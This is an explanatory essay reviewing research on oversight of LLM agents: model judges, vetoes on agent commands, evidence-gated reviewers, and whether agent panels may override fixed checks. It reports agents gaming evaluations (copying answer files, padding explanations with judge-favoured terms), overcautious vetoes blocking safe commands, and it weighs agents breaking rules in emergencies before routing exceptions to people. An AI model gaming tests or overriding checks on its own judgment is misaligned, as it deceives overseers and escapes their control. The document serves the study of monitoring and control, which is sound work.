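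The paper lists eleven failures that led to this design. In one, a model judge gave a software library 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive, although the code silently discarded errors and contained live passwords. In another, agents found files containing answers to their test and copied them, scoring 47 out of 47. Without access to the files, they scored 68.1 per cent. Another agent's score for its explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent after a model filled them with terms the judge rewarded, though the agent had become no better at finding defects.

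The judge's exact agreement with reference scores fell from 46.3 to 42.6 per cent over four rounds of changes to its instructions. Agreement rose to 51.9 per cent when the judge had to write its reasons before its score.

Ordinary code caused some of the failures, however. In an early prototype, a model replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so a program recorded a default score of 3 for everything. Those 3s were by chance closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so a second program adopted the ruined instructions as an improvement. In another case, a data-processing bug reversed some labels, and the system deleted correct tax rules to match the wrong labels. A check should have the final say only if it tests the right thing, even when it is written in code.

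Over about fifty rounds of changes, the system's safeguards logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six of these changes had passed both the mechanical checks and the grader, and only rerunning the test cases showed that they were harmful. One had lowered a success rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. The count also includes the ruined scoring guide, although the paper says elsewhere that a person caught it. The paper does not report how many good changes the checks blocked, so it can't show how much one-way authority held the system back.

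The paper has no mechanical remedy for three failures, two of which are kinds of wrongful rejection. One judge failed an agent for not mentioning a stray semicolon, even though the agent had found an illegal three-year contract term. Another judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. One-way authority does not help in these cases, because a check that can only reject answers cannot reverse a model's rejection of a good one.

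### Adding a model's veto to fixed rules

Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, measured how a model's veto affects both kinds of mistake. AgentTrust checks an agent's commands before they run and returns a verdict of allow, warn, block or review. A command that gets a warning still runs, while one marked for review waits for a person or a second policy. In the version that combines rules with a model, a block by the rules is final. Otherwise DeepSeek-V3 gives its own verdict, and the stricter of the two applies.

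The table covers two sets of test commands, one of 300 and one of 630. A dangerous command counts as missed if it should have been blocked but was allowed or received only a warning. A safe command counts as flagged if it received any verdict other than allow, even a warning. The counts were calculated from Yang's percentages and the number of commands of each kind.

| Who decides | Dangerous missed, of 129 | Safe flagged, of 133 | Dangerous missed, of 344 | Safe flagged, of 188 |
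|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 7 (5.4%) | 3 (2.3%) | 22 (6.4%) | 4 (2.1%) |
| Model alone | 3 (2.3%) | 10 (7.5%) | 6 (1.7%) | 6 (3.2%) |
| Rules, with the model's veto | 1 (0.8%) | 12 (9.0%) | 1 (0.3%) | 9 (4.8%) |

On the first set, the veto caught six more dangerous commands and flagged nine more safe ones. On the second, it caught 21 more dangerous commands and flagged five more safe ones. Yang recommends the veto where missing a dangerous command would be very harmful, and rules alone for everyday programming tools, where each needless refusal annoys the user.

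The table does not show all the errors that the veto introduced. With the veto, the share of correct verdicts on the first set fell from 95.0 to 88.0 per cent, a loss of 21 correct verdicts. Only nine of these were on safe commands. The others must have been on the 38 commands that deserved just a warning, and the model stopped at least 12 of those.

Dangerous commands are also far more common in these tests than in ordinary work. If one command in a thousand were dangerous and the first set's rates held, then out of 100,000 commands the veto would catch about five additional dangerous ones and flag about 6,700 additional safe ones. On the other hand, the test probably overstates how well the rules work, because Yang added rules after seeing which commands in the second set the earlier rules had missed.

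The number of needless blocks also depends on the model. Yang found that DeepSeek-V3 tended to be overcautious about routine commands, such as copying files to a test server. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of failures in coding agents' work, and some were systematically harsher than others. A designer who replaces the model that holds a veto therefore has to measure again how often the new one blocks needlessly.

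### A reviewer that must prove its case

A veto stops an action, but some reviewers may also put another action in its place. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested when a reviewer should have that power. In each task, an agent had chosen one of seven options. It had to satisfy a fixed constraint first, then pick the best of the options that did. Its proposal was in one of three states:

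- correct;
- in violation of the constraint;
- compliant but suboptimal, meaning that it met the constraint but a better permitted option existed.

A second agent reviewed the proposal and recommended an option. Ali applied two rules to the same review. Under free authority, any recommendation that a program could read replaced the proposal. Under the evidence gate, the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the reviewer's record proved that the proposal broke the constraint and the recommended option did not. The reviewer had to state the relevant values for both options, and a program compared them with the task's data.

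Two fairly small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, each reviewed 96 tasks of two kinds in all three states. In the spatial tasks, each policy was a point, and each of seven imaginary people had an ideal policy. The chosen policy had to lie within a set distance of one protected person's ideal, and the best policy within that limit had the smallest total distance from all seven ideals. In the portfolio tasks, the agent had to choose the public projects with the greatest benefit within limits such as a budget.

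The table shows how many percentage points more often the final choice was the best one under the evidence gate than under free authority.

| Tasks and reviewer | Correct | Violation | Compliant but suboptimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

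With free authority, each model spoiled 85 of the 96 correct spatial proposals. The gate changed none of them. It can never spoil a correct proposal or improve a compliant one, so the rule determines the signs in those two columns and only the sizes are empirical findings.

The size of the spatial effect mostly reflects how bad these models were at the task. Given free authority over the 96 compliant but suboptimal proposals, Qwen found the best option twice and Mistral six times. In an easier version with one permitted option, Qwen spoiled only eight correct proposals and Mistral five, so a stronger reviewer would probably do less damage.

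Whether the gate is worth having depends on how often each kind of proposal occurs. If the shares are *π_C*, *π_V* and *π_U*, and the effects in the table are *δ_C*, *δ_V* and *δ_U*, the expected effect is

Δ = *π_C δ_C* + *π_V δ_V* + *π_U δ_U*

Take Mistral on portfolios. If 80 per cent of proposals are correct, 10 per cent break a constraint and 10 per cent are compliant but suboptimal, then

Δ = 0.8 × 40.6 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × (−87.5) = +23.7 points

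If the shares are 30, 10 and 60 per cent, then

Δ = 0.3 × 40.6 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × (−87.5) = −40.3 points

A reviewer should therefore have less freedom to overrule a good proposer than a mediocre one. The formula measures only how often the final choice is the best one, so it treats a forbidden choice as no worse than a slightly inferior one. The gate also increased the share of final choices that met the constraint by up to 28.5 percentage points. If breaking a constraint does serious harm, the gate may be the better rule even when Δ is negative.

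Ali also had the models write their own spatial proposals. Qwen got 8 of 96 right alone. Free review by another call to the same model made seven of those wrong and corrected two others, leaving three right. With the gate, nine were right. Mistral got four right alone, six with free review and four with the gate.

The reviewers may have replaced correct proposals because the form asked them for a recommendation. To test this, Ali repeated 48 of the spatial tasks with an explicit choice to retain, replace or escalate. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but also all 48 suboptimal ones and 19 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced every correct proposal with a worse one, and three of its replacements broke the constraint. Neither model escalated a case, so a designer cannot rely on a reviewer to pass difficult cases to a person just because the option exists.

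A review's evidence needs checking even when repeating the review gives the same verdict. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that a model auditor can reach the same verdict each time but give different reasons for it. For subjective instructions, the stability of its reasoning ranged from 35 to 83 per cent.

In the router case, an evidence gate would let a reviewer cancel the plan to take the device out of service if the reviewer cited a status record showing no healthy spare. A reviewer that merely preferred a different repair would have to persuade a person. Ali suggests a similar division but does not test it.

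### Agent ballots behind a fixed check

In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Nakatsu and Wang (2026) combined voting, a model reviewer and fixed checks in one system, then removed parts to see what each contributed. Three Gemini 2.5 Pro agents each drafted a sales message and voted on the drafts. A director model set the strategy, a monitor model compared the winning draft with the seller's written rules, and a program rejected any message without a question mark. The simulated customer granted a meeting only if a message contained certain kinds of phrase.

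In a second, harder scenario, the customer demanded that the agents follow a link to a confidentiality agreement, which their rules forbade. The agents correctly refused, but the customer would not discuss anything else. Some versions of the scenario then erased the agents' record of the conversation and sent a recovery message.

| Version | Meetings granted, of 5 runs | Median model calls |
|---|---|---|
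| **First scenario** | | |
| Three-agent vote only | 0 | 24 |
| With director and written rules | 1 | 28 |
| With monitor and fixed check as well | 2 | 32 |
| **Forbidden link** | | |
| Full system, no recovery | 0 | 24 |
| Recovery, message written by a model | 5 | 27 |
| Recovery, message written in advance | 5 | 24 |

With only five runs, the difference between one meeting and two could be chance, so the first scenario does not show that the monitor or the check improved results. The recovery procedure clearly helped, but Nakatsu and Wang had written the prepared message to satisfy the simulated customer's conditions, and real customers do not publish their conditions.

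The fifth row is the most relevant to authority. A program tested each of the model's recovery messages for the required phrases before sending it. The program rejected all five messages, four of which the monitor had approved, and sent the prepared text instead. The prepared text therefore produced the five meetings in that row.

The check accepted fewer phrases than the customer did, so we can't conclude that the check was right and the monitor wrong. Some of the rejected messages might have succeeded, but nobody can find out because the system did not save them. The model's instructions had also left out one of the requirements. A system that gives a check the final decision should save what the check rejects, so that its operator can find out how often the check is wrong.

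The agents also got out of the deadlock without breaking a rule, by sending a permitted message instead of following the forbidden link. Before anyone considers an exception, the system should look for a permitted action that would achieve the same goal.

### When every agent says the rule is wrong

Sometimes there is no such action, and every agent says that the rule is mistaken. They may be right. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the agents' instructions allowed three new examples per change, but the check rejected any change with more than one. It rejected two changes for having too many examples, and both seem to have followed the instructions. An agent that complained would have had a good case, but the right fix was to make the two limits match, not to let the agent ignore one.

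A unanimous objection from a panel of agents is useful evidence that a rule has blocked a request wrongly, even when it is a poor reason to override the rule. Suppose a check blocks 1,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly. The panel reviews every block and unanimously objects to 90 of the wrongful ones and 45 of the 900 rightful ones. If a unanimous objection were enough to release a request, the system would carry out 45 forbidden actions, a third of all those released. If the 135 objections go to a person instead, that person can find 90 of the 100 mistakes by reviewing about a seventh of the blocks.

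Letting the agents bypass the rule when they agree would also defeat the purpose of the check, which is to stay in force even when they all make the same mistake. An attacker could then get past it just by persuading the whole panel.

The block should therefore stay in place while the system sends the request, the rule and the agents' reasons to someone authorized to grant an exception, such as a manager for a refund above the limit. The manager can decide that case, but whoever is responsible for the policy should decide whether to change the rule, because one customer may deserve a refund without justifying a higher limit for everyone.

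An exception should cover one action on one order or device, expire soon, and work only once. The check can verify it like any other approval. Temporarily switching off the check is much riskier. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) ran commands that its security layer should block, first with the layer on and then with it off. In 88 valid comparisons, 45 commands that the layer had blocked ran once it was off. The test also disproved the assumption that a system that blocks writing to a file will also block deleting it, so an approval should name the exact operation.

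Agents can safely trigger some small exceptions themselves. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a change is normally limited to two edits to the instructions, but the limit rises to five if a separate diagnosing agent reports that the instructions need a larger restructuring. The agent that writes the change cannot raise the limit, code still caps the number of edits, and the system can undo the change if results get worse.

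### When blocking does harm

The case for letting agents override a check is strongest when waiting is itself harmful. Suppose a faulty router is flooding the network with bad traffic, a rule forbids taking it out of service because it has no spare, and no engineer is responding. The agents all agree that the rule makes no sense here, since the router is doing more harm than its absence would.

If such objections are right two times in three, as in the example above, the agents' case is easy to put in numbers. Say that obeying a mistaken block costs 5,000 by the time an engineer arrives, and that wrongly breaking the rule costs 4,000. Breaking the rule then saves an average of

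(2/3 × 5,000) − (1/3 × 4,000) = 2,000

In this situation, strict obedience makes the expected outcome worse.

But the operator can do the same calculation in advance and write the result into the rule. The check could let the system isolate a router that has no spare if the network's own measurements show damage above a set level, the on-call engineer has not answered for five minutes, and the system can restore the router afterwards. Code can test all three conditions, as it can with the hospitals' emergency exception. If the agents' consensus could override the check, the two-in-three figure would stop being reliable once an attacker learned that a convincing emergency was enough.

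Nobody can foresee every emergency, so a strict order of authority will sometimes allow avoidable harm. The operator can limit that harm by choosing carefully what the system does while it waits, since changing nothing may not be the safest option. For the faulty router, slowing its traffic may do less damage than leaving it alone or shutting it down. If both a wrong action and a few minutes' delay could kill someone, the operator needs a person on duty who can decide within that time, and should not hand the decision to the system without one.
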